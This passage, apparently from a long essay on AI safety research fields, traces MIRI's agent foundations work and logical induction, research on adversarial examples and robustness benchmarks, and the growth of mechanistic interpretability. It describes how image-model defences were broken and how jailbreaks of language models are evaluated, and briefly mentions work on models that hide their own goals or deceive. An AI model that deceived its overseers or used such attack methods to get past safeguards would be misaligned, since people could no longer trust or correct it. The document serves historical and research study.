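Six supporting papers went into more detail, and MIRI hoped that their open problems would guide newcomers. Many of MIRI's problems required a definition, whereas most of Thurston's questions about three-manifolds could be answered with a proof or a program. This made it hard for a newcomer to tell whether an answer to one of MIRI's problems was right.

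In July 2016 the institute announced a second agenda, on machine learning, and MIRI's *New paper* (2016) said that researchers would spend about half their time on it. The 2014 agenda was named "Agent Foundations" at that point to tell the two apart.

### Uncertainty about logical facts

Soares and Fallenstein explain logical uncertainty with a sealed box. A ball goes in, a complicated machine moves it about, and it comes out of one of two chutes. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box has ordinary uncertainty, which probability theory can handle. Someone with the full plans may still have logical uncertainty, because tracing the ball's path takes too long, even though they could find the answer just by thinking if they had enough time.

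Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical facts. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A sensible person who has not calculated the digit would give the claim a probability of about 10 percent. But the theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, and in formal logic a true mathematical claim follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim about π is true, a perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating the digit. If it is false, the same argument applied to its negation forces its probability down to 0.

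An AI system would face this problem whenever it considered a plan's effects or tried to predict what a program would do.

### How logical induction works

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. Each day a slow theorem-proving process adds to a list of proved statements, and the reasoner sets prices for sentences in a formal language. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10 percent. Computer programs act as traders, buying and selling shares at these prices.

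A trader's shares may not pay out for a long time, so the definition values them in every world that is still plausible. A plausible world is a way of labelling all sentences true or false that does not contradict anything proved so far. If Tᵢ stands for the trades on day i, including the cash paid or received, the trader's position on day n in world W is worth

W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ).

The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, have a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, it risks a fixed sum and can gain without end. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit them. (Polynomial time means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number.)

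Suppose the reasoner knows that a program outputs either 0 or 1, and prices the two claims at 70 and 60 cents. A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.30 and will owe exactly $1. If prices like these persisted, the trader could repeat the trade every day and gain without limit. A logical inductor must therefore bring the sum of the two prices close to $1, even if nobody has run the program.

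A similar argument applies to the digits of π. If the reasoner keeps pricing "the nth digit is a 7" at 5 cents, a trader who buys one share on each of 1,000 digits spends $50 and collects about $100, since about a tenth of the digits are 7s. To limit its risk, the trader waits for old shares to pay out before buying many new ones. The price has to approach 10 cents if no efficient method predicts the digits better.

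There are prices that no such trader can exploit. For any single trader, there are prices at which it would not trade. The algorithm combines more and more traders into one "supertrader" and sets each day's prices so that the supertrader has almost nothing to gain. This method also handles sentences that refer to their own price. If a sentence means "my price today is below 50 cents", its price approaches 50 cents over time.

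### What it solved and what it left open

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, some of them for decades, and their algorithm has twelve. They designed it only so that a computer could run it and efficient traders could not exploit it, then proved that the other ten properties follow. This is good evidence that their two-property definition captures something real about reasoning, because a definition tailored to specific properties would not also produce ten others.

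The algorithm lacks three of the properties. It does not become certain of a general law by seeing more and more instances of it, which is incompatible with some of the other properties. It is also far too slow to use, and it cannot direct its effort to the facts that matter for a decision. It is unclear whether the algorithm has the other two properties, one of which is giving sensible answers to questions such as what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. An agent needs something similar to consider actions it will not take, so the agenda's problem of logical counterfactuals remained open.

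The good behaviour is also guaranteed only in the long run. Changing the prices on any finite number of days does not stop a market from being a logical inductor, so its prices could be nonsense for the first billion days. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

Outsiders did build on logical induction. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty and adapts its market to other kinds of claim. But researchers could not use logical induction for everyday calculations, so it did not do for agent foundations what Feynman diagrams did for particle physics.

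### Private by default

In 2017 MIRI began a new programme to find an alternative to the training methods behind modern machine learning. Nate Soares announced in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) that most of the institute's results would stay private unless someone specifically decided to release them. The older work on agent foundations would continue alongside the new programme.

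Soares gave several reasons for keeping research private. A better understanding of how to aim an AI system might also help people build more powerful ones, and it was hard to tell in advance which ideas were dangerous. He said researchers had reported thinking more freely in private, and he thought explaining half-formed ideas took time and helped few people. He compared the institute's notes to Michael Faraday's laboratory journals, which most physicists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into equations.

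He expected substantial drawbacks. The institute would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get outside criticism, and show donors what they were paying for. In a comment under *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), Ben Pace wrote that he thought a closed-by-default policy was bad for building a field. MIRI had accepted this because its only aim at the time was research progress.

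MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quotes Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed", though he was uncertain why. Because the research was private, nobody outside could help him find out, and other researchers were left without a record of what not to try.

A lack of money was not the problem. MIRI (2020) called its funding good, and MIRI (2024) reported spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023.

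### The separate agendas of 2021–2023

Meanwhile, other people started their own theoretical programmes. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond and a thief tampers with the camera. The problem is how developers can train the system to report that the diamond is gone when they see only the camera's picture.

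In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, the idea that training with rewards gives a system many separate drives, each active in certain situations, rather than the single goal others had expected. John Wentworth's natural abstractions hypothesis is that very different minds will settle on many of the same concepts, such as "tree", because these summarize the world efficiently. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel began publishing in 2020, is a theory of learning for agents whose surroundings are too complicated to model exactly.

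These groups read and criticised each other's work, mostly on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. Christiano's organisation offered prizes for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge and answered many proposals with counterexamples. In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner worked through Wentworth's theorems and argued that they fell well short of supporting his main claims. Turner and colleagues tested ideas from shard theory on a small network trained to find cheese in mazes.

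But groups built on each other's results much less often. Each agenda had its own definitions, and a theorem about markets in logical sentences was of little use to someone studying how rewards affect a neural network. The work was partly fragmented, though some of this was harmless because the agendas were not all about the same question. Counting citations between them would better measure how separate they were, but the usual indexes leave out forum posts, where much of the work appears.

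### Why agent foundations lost momentum

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. One staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was still what the institute did best. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month. AI had advanced quickly, and Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, were increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time. A reader of MIRI's newsletter (2024) asked why the institute would not keep sponsoring the work, since the point of a pause is to use the extra time for something.

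The rapid progress of language models explains the timing of this decision well. It probably also drew newcomers elsewhere, because they could now run experiments on systems that resembled the ones they worried about. But it cannot explain why MIRI gave half its research time to machine learning in 2016 and started its engineering programme in 2017, years before ChatGPT.

A longer-standing weakness was that no experiment could settle the main disputes. Researchers could check the proofs, but they had to rely on judgement to decide whether a definition captured what matters about an agent. Soares admitted that people would have to assess the institute's progress mostly by abstract arguments. Pure mathematics has no experiments either, but topologists already agreed that the Poincaré conjecture was worth proving, whereas most AI researchers did not agree that agent foundations was worth doing.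 Soares wrote that people looked at the institute "kind of funny" when it got excited about logical induction.

The contrast between agent foundations and measurable problems has become sharper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten failures, such as deception, chosen partly because public benchmarks could measure success. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. Chen and colleagues give eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a task that is hard to supervise.

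Training was slow too. According to Soares, MIRI had only known how to speed up its older work by hiring "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician" whose taste in research had to match its own very closely. MIRI offered newcomers a research guide and exercises, which could shorten the apprenticeship but gave a doctoral student little prospect of a career. Thurston's readers could earn credit for working out his hints, but Soares complained that no AI venue would publish a paper whose main result was that its authors were now less confused.

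The institute's privacy seems to be a smaller cause, because it applied mainly to the newer programme, and theoretical work such as Garrabrant's continued to appear in public. Privacy may still have done some harm by making the institute less visible to potential recruits as other kinds of alignment research were growing.

*Big Picture AI Safety*, based on 17 interviews with AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024, found that the mistakes they named most often included relying on overly theoretical arguments and being too insular. Many also criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, so the interviews don't include its view.

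### The case for many agendas and for patience

In a pre-paradigmatic field, pursuing several agendas may be a sensible hedge. If nobody knows which approach will work on very capable systems, researchers who all take the same one could all fail together. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* makes this argument for funding outside researchers, whose work should be "uncorrelated" with the company's own in case the dominant methods stop working. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), is pursuing a portfolio of neglected approaches for similar reasons (interview in Reed, 2026).

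Hedging like this works only if researchers eventually compare the approaches and drop the bad ones. But the agendas of 2021–2023 had no agreed measure of success, so each could continue for as long as its founders believed in it. Concentrating on one agenda would have made it easier to train newcomers and reuse results, but it would have been risky in 2014, when the obvious candidate was MIRI's and hardly anyone expected language models to matter so much.

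The other defence is that theory often becomes useful only later. Soares pointed to complex numbers, which mathematicians were slow to accept as useful, and to Maxwell's equations. Both theories succeeded, so they do not show how often theories become useful. Agent foundations has had some successes of this kind. MIRI researchers helped write a 2019 paper on learned optimisation, which warned that a trained system might pursue a goal of its own and hide it. Researchers now test language models for this behaviour.

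The main difficulty with this defence is time. A theory that takes thirty years is of little use to alignment if superintelligent AI arrives in five, and people who work on agent foundations accept this. Gillen, a leading researcher, writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that delaying it is generally a higher priority. He thinks it is still worth adding to the knowledge that alignment will need. If governments did delay superintelligence, someone would need to have kept the research going.

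### The subfield in 2025 and 2026

For a while after June 2024, it was unclear who would pay for the work. Abram Demski, a member of the team, had been out of a job for over a month when he wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. Others continued as independent researchers or in small groups such as Dovetail.

Public money for alignment theory then increased. UK AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) offered over £15 million worldwide. The fund has since passed £27 million, with contributions from OpenAI (about £5.6 million) and others. It supports work in areas such as computational complexity and game theory, and its scope is much broader than agent foundations.

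In June 2026, researchers from AISI and Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn, founded Sequent, soon renamed Resolution. In July, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, $52 million of which depends on how hiring goes and on its computing needs. The whole grant is more than 20 times what MIRI spent in its most expensive recent year, though agent foundations is only one part of Resolution's work.

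Its new Agent Foundations team consists of Gillen, Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They are working on how minds form concepts, trust between agents, and better foundations for game theory. They plan to hire experienced researchers first and take on interns and junior staff later, which would again give the subfield a place to train new researchers.

They also hope AI will speed up their research. In October, a Resolution researcher had AI agents write a machine-checkable proof of the resolution of singularities, a major theorem in geometry (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 478*). The proof took about a week, about $135,000 in computing costs and 600,000 lines of code. The theorem is part of the mathematics of neural networks, and the agents could closely follow existing proofs. Agent foundations often lacks the right definitions, so AI agents have less to follow there, and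 Gillen is not sure how much AI will help.

The subfield has its own meetings, including a conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2025, but it is a small part of alignment research. The *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) drew more than 200 people, mainly to discuss interpretability, oversight, evaluation and governance. Alignment Journal, which has Kosoy on its editorial board and pays its reviewers, now offers theorists the kind of peer-reviewed venue that Soares lacked in 2018.

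Newcomers are also arriving from other disciplines. Cryptographers lead RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, which aims to define safety precisely and design systems that provably meet the definition. Cryptographers have turned vague ideas such as secrecy into definitions that other researchers could challenge and build on. RESI's founders have experience doing this, which MIRI's founders mostly lacked, but they will still have to persuade other researchers that their definitions are the right ones.

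## Adversarial examples: rapid growth around one benchmark

Unlike agent foundations, research on adversarial examples has had, almost from the start, an experiment that is easy to run and can settle disputes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs that a neural network sorts into categories such as "cat" or "truck". Researchers have written more than 13,000 papers on the subject and have most often compared defences on one small set of images, with one fixed limit on how much an attacker may change.

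### The 2013 discovery

Spammers had been rewording messages to get past filters for years, and security researchers had studied how they did it. More surprisingly, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that they could make a good network misclassify a photograph it had classified correctly by changing the pixels so slightly that people usually saw no difference. To explain how a network could do well on new photographs but fail on ones that looked the same, they guessed that such images are so rare that they hardly ever turn up in a test set, even though one lies close to nearly every ordinary image.

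Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simpler explanation. A network largely adds up its inputs, so thousands of tiny changes can together make a large difference to the output. From this idea they derived a "simple and fast" way to produce adversarial examples. They then trained a network on these examples, a defence known as adversarial training, and it also got better at recognising ordinary handwritten digits. Anyone with a trained network could now make as many adversarial examples as they liked and test a defence against them.

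### The fixed limit

To compare defences, researchers had to agree on how large a change to allow. Their usual test set is CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten categories, such as aeroplanes, frogs and ships. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, three for each of its 1,024 pixels. In the standard task, an attacker may change every number by up to 8. Researchers write this limit as ε = 8/255 because they rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1.

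Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network gets right whatever the attacker does within the limit. For a network f and n test images x₁, …, xₙ with correct labels y₁, …, yₙ,

robust accuracy = (1/n) × (number of images i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every allowed δ).

Here δ is a list of 3,072 changes, and it is allowed if none of them is larger than ε in either direction.

Suppose a network classifies nine out of ten unaltered images correctly, so its ordinary accuracy is 90 percent. If some allowed change would make it fail on four of those nine, its robust accuracy is 50 percent.

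Each number can shift by any whole amount from −8 to 8, so a single photograph has up to 17³⁰⁷² versions, too many to try them all. A test has to search for harmful changes, and it may miss some. If it finds a harmful change for only one of the four vulnerable images, it gives a score of 80 percent when the true figure is 50. Scores from such tests are therefore upper limits on the true figure. Researchers can sometimes prove that no harmful change exists, but so far this has worked best for networks that are not very accurate. One network on the public leaderboard is provably robust on 32 percent of the images, but it classifies only 45 percent correctly when they are unaltered.

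Because the limit was fixed, two groups that used the same images and the same ε could compare their results directly. The agreement on seven viruses played roughly the same role in phage research.

### Growth in papers

Nicholas Carlini (2018), who specialises in attacks on machine-learning systems, linked his reading list for newcomers to a full list of papers on adversarial examples. The full list had more than 1,000 entries by November 2019. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, it had 13,697 when updates ended in September 2025, so the total had doubled roughly every year and a half. Researchers there then trained a program on the list to identify later papers, and it had found 2,806 by September 2026. The program also accepts doubtful cases, so its count is not directly comparable with the earlier totals.

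These are counts of papers, not of researchers, and machine learning as a whole was growing fast in the same years. Still, it was unusually easy to start work on the problem. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Position* (2025) that the early problems had clear goals, fairly simple models and straightforward measures of success. A student needed only a public set of images, a small network and an idea for a defence. Worry that criminals might fool real systems also drew people in, and it is hard to say how much each factor contributed. The public leaderboard cannot have started the growth, because it opened in 2020, when there were already more than 1,000 papers.

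### Defences that did not work

Many of the new papers proposed defences, and other researchers soon found that a lot of them failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that argued without a proof for robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven of the nine relied on an effect that made the usual tests fail. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set.

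The usual tests search step by step, using the network's calculations to estimate which small change will do the most harm. The seven defences made this estimate useless, for example by adding randomness or a processing step with abrupt jumps. The search then got stuck, and the defenders concluded that no harmful changes existed.

Some simple checks could have shown researchers that their tests were unreliable. A test with no limit on the changes can replace the whole picture, so accuracy should fall to zero. If it does not, the search is not working properly. Random guessing also should not find harmful changes that a systematic search has missed.

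Two years later, tests designed for the particular defence had become the norm. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramer, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The researchers behind these defences had tried to tailor their tests, but all thirteen failed anyway. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues had already written in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that most papers proposing defences "are quickly shown to be incorrect".

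According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), researchers have broken more than 50 defences published at top venues. This total doesn't give a failure rate, because people who re-test defences can pick ones that look weak. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's figure of seven out of nine is a better guide to how common the problem was in 2018, because they examined every paper at one conference that fitted their description.

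Carlini blamed incentives, arguing that someone who has spent six months building a defence has no reason to try hard to break it, because a broken defence is a negative result and hard to publish. Breaking someone else's defence was much better for a career. The re-examination of the ICLR papers won a best-paper award at ICML, as Carlini mentions in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018).

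### The leaderboard

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard with a common test, so rankings no longer depended on the tests each group had chosen for itself. The test, AutoAttack, combines four methods of searching for adversarial examples. In an earlier large study, it had almost always measured lower robustness than the original papers reported. The leaderboard excludes defences that only obstruct the search. Croce and colleagues also released software for using more than 80 robust networks, which made it easier to build on earlier work.

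The table shows the best score on the standard CIFAR-10 task by the year each network appeared, based on the entries on RobustBench in April 2026.

| By the end of | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 66.6% |
| 2022 | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 73.7% |

The failure rate has fallen from 56 to 26 percent. Four published defences at the bottom of the same list score below 2 percent.

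The leaderboard had no entries from after 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the 2024 record holder first. Researchers still work on the task, though. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) uses the same images and ε to test a training method that needs less compute. The method reaches 50.45 percent, about half a percentage point more than the best published method of that kind.

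Beating the record now takes substantial resources. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the record-holding model at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American government laboratory. They used 300 million artificial images, compared with the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10 itself.

A ranking by robust accuracy also makes it easy to overlook that defended networks are less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 98 defended networks on the standard CIFAR-10 task with ordinary ones. On unaltered images, the defended networks scored 7.6 percentage points lower on average than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and 12 points lower than the best ordinary network. Papers on defences rarely report this gap.

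Even AutoAttack, the common test, can overestimate a network's robustness. The network Bunzel names as the most robust scored 75.3 percent on it, but a more thorough test on the leaderboard lowers that to 73.1 percent, which puts the network in second place.

### Was it lock-in?

In July 2018, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that papers on defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" with no link to any specific security concern. Their co-authors included Ian Goodfellow, who had helped devise the fast method in 2014. They cited 70 papers that treated resistance to small changes as a form of security. But a real attacker seldom has to keep a change small. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers don't mind as long as they can follow the fight.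 A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can put mud on the licence plate. The group admitted that they could not find a compelling case in which the attacker needed an undetectable change (quoted in Modern Descartes, *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review*).

Gilmer and colleagues accepted studying small changes to inputs as a way to learn how networks work, but they objected to calling the results security. The field was also mildly fragmented. As they noted, this work had developed without close connections to older research on spam, malware and network intrusions, where the attackers were real.

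The task has another flaw, which took longer to find. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the altered images that had fooled their network and estimated that about 10 percent of adversarial images no longer fit their original label. If an altered picture of a horse no longer looks like a horse, the benchmark still counts any answer other than "horse" as a mistake. People would therefore score only about 90 percent. The study was small, but a separate calculation based on how scores rise with computing power also predicted that networks would level off near 90 percent. Reaching human performance with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available in 2024.

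Whether this is premature lock-in depends on whether one looks at the method or the problem. Nearly all the leading networks on the leaderboard use adversarial training. Its position is justified, since it was one of the two defences in the 2018 re-examination that did not rely on the testing fault. However, the leaderboard's ban on defences that are hard to test may have disadvantaged some rival methods.

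The criticism applies more strongly to the choice of problem. Researchers settled on small pixel changes before anyone had established that these mattered for security, and results obtained under a different limit were hard to compare with earlier ones. This probably kept people on the task after its faults were well known. But much of the subfield moved on when language models became important, and the papers Waseda University lists for August 2026 also cover malware, financial fraud and traffic signs.

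### What a decade achieved

Rando and colleagues, who include Carlini and Florian Tramèr, write that after ten years even the toy problem is largely unsolved, and many evaluations still lack rigour. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) found that methods for assessing attacks were often flawed or inconsistent, so a claim of robustness may rest on a weak attack.

They nevertheless defend the fixed task. A network that fails against an attacker limited to tiny changes will also fail against one with more freedom, so robustness to small changes is necessary for security, though not sufficient. And if researchers cannot solve a carefully limited problem, they are unlikely to solve a vaguer one.

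A better argument for the task is that it exposed false claims. Each defence paper stated exactly what an attacker could do, so other people could test its claims within those rules. If the papers had promised only "better security", their authors could have dismissed every successful attack as unfair. The rise from 44 to 74 percent is a weaker argument, because it is unclear whether it has made any real system safer.

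### From images to language models

Many of the same people now work on language models. RobustBench's first four authors all helped build JailbreakBench, a 2024 benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. The practice of tailoring tests to a defence carried over, but so did the old evaluation mistakes. Rando and colleagues cite several language model defences that looked more robust in their original evaluations than in later ones.

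The fixed limit ε did not carry over to language models. It makes sense for images because a large enough change to the picture also changes the right answer. A language model should not explain how to build a bomb however the request is worded, so there is no natural limit on how much an attacker may change the wording. "Harmful" is also hard to define precisely. Researchers usually ask another language model to judge, but judges make mistakes, and a defence that filters answers with a similar model can score nearly perfectly because the judge misses the same harmful answers as the filter. Automated search works much less well on text than on images, and people still find the strongest attacks by hand.

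Gilmer's group had asked researchers to study real threats, and jailbreaks are one. Rando and colleagues consider the view that the field has finally moved to the right problem. They agree that a clear and immediate danger is worth demonstrating even if nobody can measure it exactly. For scientific understanding, though, they would prefer narrower, formally defined problems, such as one in which an attacker can add only a prefix of fixed length. Few researchers have wanted to work on such artificial problems. Companies can point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones, but the improvement is mostly against typical attacks, and rare successful attacks matter more as models become more capable.

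*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* predicts that outsiders will re-test fewer defences than they did for images, because large models are expensive to run and current attacks are inefficient. This may be too pessimistic, since researchers have already broken several defences for language models. A more persistent problem is that companies keep many leading models private and update them without notice, so an outsider who breaks a defence one month may not be able to repeat the test on the same system the next.

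## Mechanistic interpretability: why it grew quickly

Research on adversarial examples grew around a test that gave every defence a score. Mechanistic interpretability has also grown quickly, although its researchers have never agreed on such a score. They try to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations, much as a programmer might reverse-engineer a program without its source code. The subfield began with a few people around Chris Olah, who worked on it at Google, then OpenAI, then Anthropic.

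### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations, such as a wheel in a photograph. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. *Zoom In*, the 2020 article in which Olah's group set out the approach, gives the example of a neuron (a single unit of the network) that responds to cars. It takes its input from neurons that respond to windows and wheels, and responds most when the windows are above the wheels.

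Many neurons are harder to interpret. One in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The network also spreads its car feature over neurons in the next layer that mainly respond to dogs. Olah's group thought this let the network represent more features than it had neurons, which works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Researchers therefore look for features in combinations of neurons as well as in single ones.

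### A worked case: the induction head

A language model works with text in the form of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token the model holds a list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that list. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that copy information from one token's list to another's. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, write what a head adds at position i as

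hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ.

Here xⱼ is the list of numbers at position j, and Aᵢⱼ is the weight the head gives to that position. W_V and W_O are tables of learned weights that determine what the head copies. Researchers can therefore study separately where a head copies from and what it copies.

Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and each word is one token. Two heads in different layers can together produce the continuation "sat":

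1. The first head copies information from each token to the one after it. The list for "sat" now includes the fact that the previous token was "cat".
2. At the second "cat", the second head gives most weight to any position whose previous token was "cat". This is the position of "sat".
3. The second head copies "sat" from there, which makes "sat" more likely as the next token.

The second head, called an induction head, needs the output of the first, so it cannot form in a model with only one layer. If A came before B earlier in the text, the two heads make B more likely after the next A, whatever A and B are. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identified induction heads by giving models random tokens and then repeating them. A model cannot have memorised these sequences, so it has to use the pattern.

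They also argued that induction heads produce much of in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as its input gets longer. They measured this in 34 models by comparing the prediction error at the 50th token with the error at the 500th. The difference grew abruptly early in training, just when induction heads formed. When they changed the models' design so that the heads formed at a different time, the increase in in-context learning shifted too. They also switched off attention heads in more than 50,000 tests. They rated the evidence as strong and causal for small models made only of attention heads, but medium and mostly correlational for large models.

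Neel Nanda, who worked on both reports, said in his talk *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability* that induction heads also appeared in models with 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). A pattern first explained in a tiny model was therefore relevant to large ones. Mullins thought a small network of scientists needs this kind of research success before it can grow.

### From image models to language models

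Olah started trying to explain neurons using their weights in 2018. The online journal Distill had published his earlier studies of what neurons respond to, and in March 2020 it published *Zoom In*. By then he had given a keynote talk on the paper's ideas and presented them informally at several research institutes, much as members of Price's invisible colleges did.

*Zoom In*, the group's programme statement, claims that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect them into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The group deliberately stated these claims strongly, knowing some might be wrong, and noted that one of three founding claims about cells, from 1839, had been badly wrong. In a forum post about *Zoom In*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that these were testable claims on which "you might actually be able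 to build a field".

Researchers first studied networks that classify images. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that when he and Olah left OpenAI to start the company, they made interpretability central to it and turned to language models. This meant starting again with very simple cases. Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two layers, while GPT-3, a leading language model of the time, had 96. They also left out MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a language model's parameters, because they had made much less progress in understanding them.

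### Writing for beginners

The Circuits articles in Distill were full of pictures, so a newcomer who knew little mathematics could look at the images that most strongly activated a neuron and judge whether "curve detector" was a good name for it. *Zoom In* also has a glossary. The 2021 report is far more mathematical, but Elhage and colleagues published videos that cover much of the same material.

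There is some evidence that people learned from this writing. The forum post *Transformer Circuits* recommends the videos, and its author had watched all of them. The Bau Lab, a university research group, based a teaching chapter on the two Anthropic reports. But this evidence comes from people who liked the material, and there is little record of readers who gave up.

The informal format also let researchers publish unfinished arguments. Olsson and colleagues wanted to make it normal to report indirect evidence "even when it is not fully conclusive". A conventional journal might have asked them to wait. But *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) notes that research databases miss much of the early work because it appeared on blogs and forums. Academics who relied on those databases could easily overlook it.

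### The 200 problems

Nanda left Anthropic and began writing for people who wanted to join the subfield. Around the end of 2022 he published *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts with advice and reading for each group of problems. He also wrote a guide to getting started and a long explanation of the jargon.

He graded the problems by difficulty, from A to D. A beginner could probably finish an A problem in a few days to two weeks, after some preparation. A B problem would take at least several weeks, and a C problem could fill an internship of two or three months. D problems were ambitious ideas that still needed planning. One of the easier kinds of project was to train a small model on a task such as adding five-digit numbers and work out how the model did it.

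Many of the problems had no definite end. A newcomer who thinks a neuron represents a certain concept can always test more inputs, and Nanda warned in his talk that it is very easy to fool oneself with a beautiful story. But newcomers could check their ideas by experiment. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. MIRI's open problems in agent foundations offered no such way to check whether a definition was right.

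Readers noticed the list. Jay Bailey made the *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability* so that people could sort the problems by difficulty, find collaborators and avoid repeating each other's work. Calvin University included the list in the introductory material for a 2023 course, along with an interpretability hackathon. In early 2023, someone recommended it in the forum thread *What's the simplest concrete unsolved problem in AI alignment*, but said they had not read it closely.

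This shows that people knew about the list, but not how many of them solved a problem or stayed in the subfield. Bailey's spreadsheet has a column for existing work, so someone could make a rough count, but nobody seems to have published one.

The list also went out of date faster than Thurston's 24 questions, which lasted three decades. In July 2024 Nanda stopped recommending the list as a source of worthwhile problems, partly because it did not mention sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as combinations of items from a large dictionary. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a newer survey of the main problems, with about 30 contributors from 18 organisations.

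### TransformerLens

Anthropic's researchers had an internal tool called Garcon for examining language models. When Nanda tried to do research on his own, he was frustrated that nothing similar was freely available, so in 2022 he released TransformerLens, a software library modelled on Garcon. With a few lines of code, a user can load a model, record its activations, and change or delete any of them while the model runs. A beginner could switch off an attention head on the first day instead of spending weeks writing the software to do it.

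Nanda's role resembles Dyson's in the spread of Feynman diagrams, but the library made it easier to work without a teacher, because students could run someone else's code and check whether they got the same result. Connor Kissane used it to reproduce part of the induction-head study, though it is unclear how much help he had.

The project's page lists eight pieces of research that used the library. Nanda was an author of five but not of the other three, which suggests that the tool had begun to spread beyond its creator by 2023. The selection is too small to show how widely people used the library, and some of these researchers might have written their own software without it.

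The library has also outlasted Nanda's day-to-day involvement. Joseph Bloom took over maintaining it, as an earlier release on PyPI's *TransformerLens* page shows, and Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson now run it. It supports more than 9,000 models of over 50 types, including a few that are designed differently from the usual language model. Researchers have also released other shared resources, such as the code notebooks accompanying *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which reproduce important findings in the subfield.

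### Small models

Many problems in mechanistic interpretability needed only a small model and a free online notebook with a single graphics card. This let students and people between jobs do original research, even though most universities already lacked the resources to train the leading language models.

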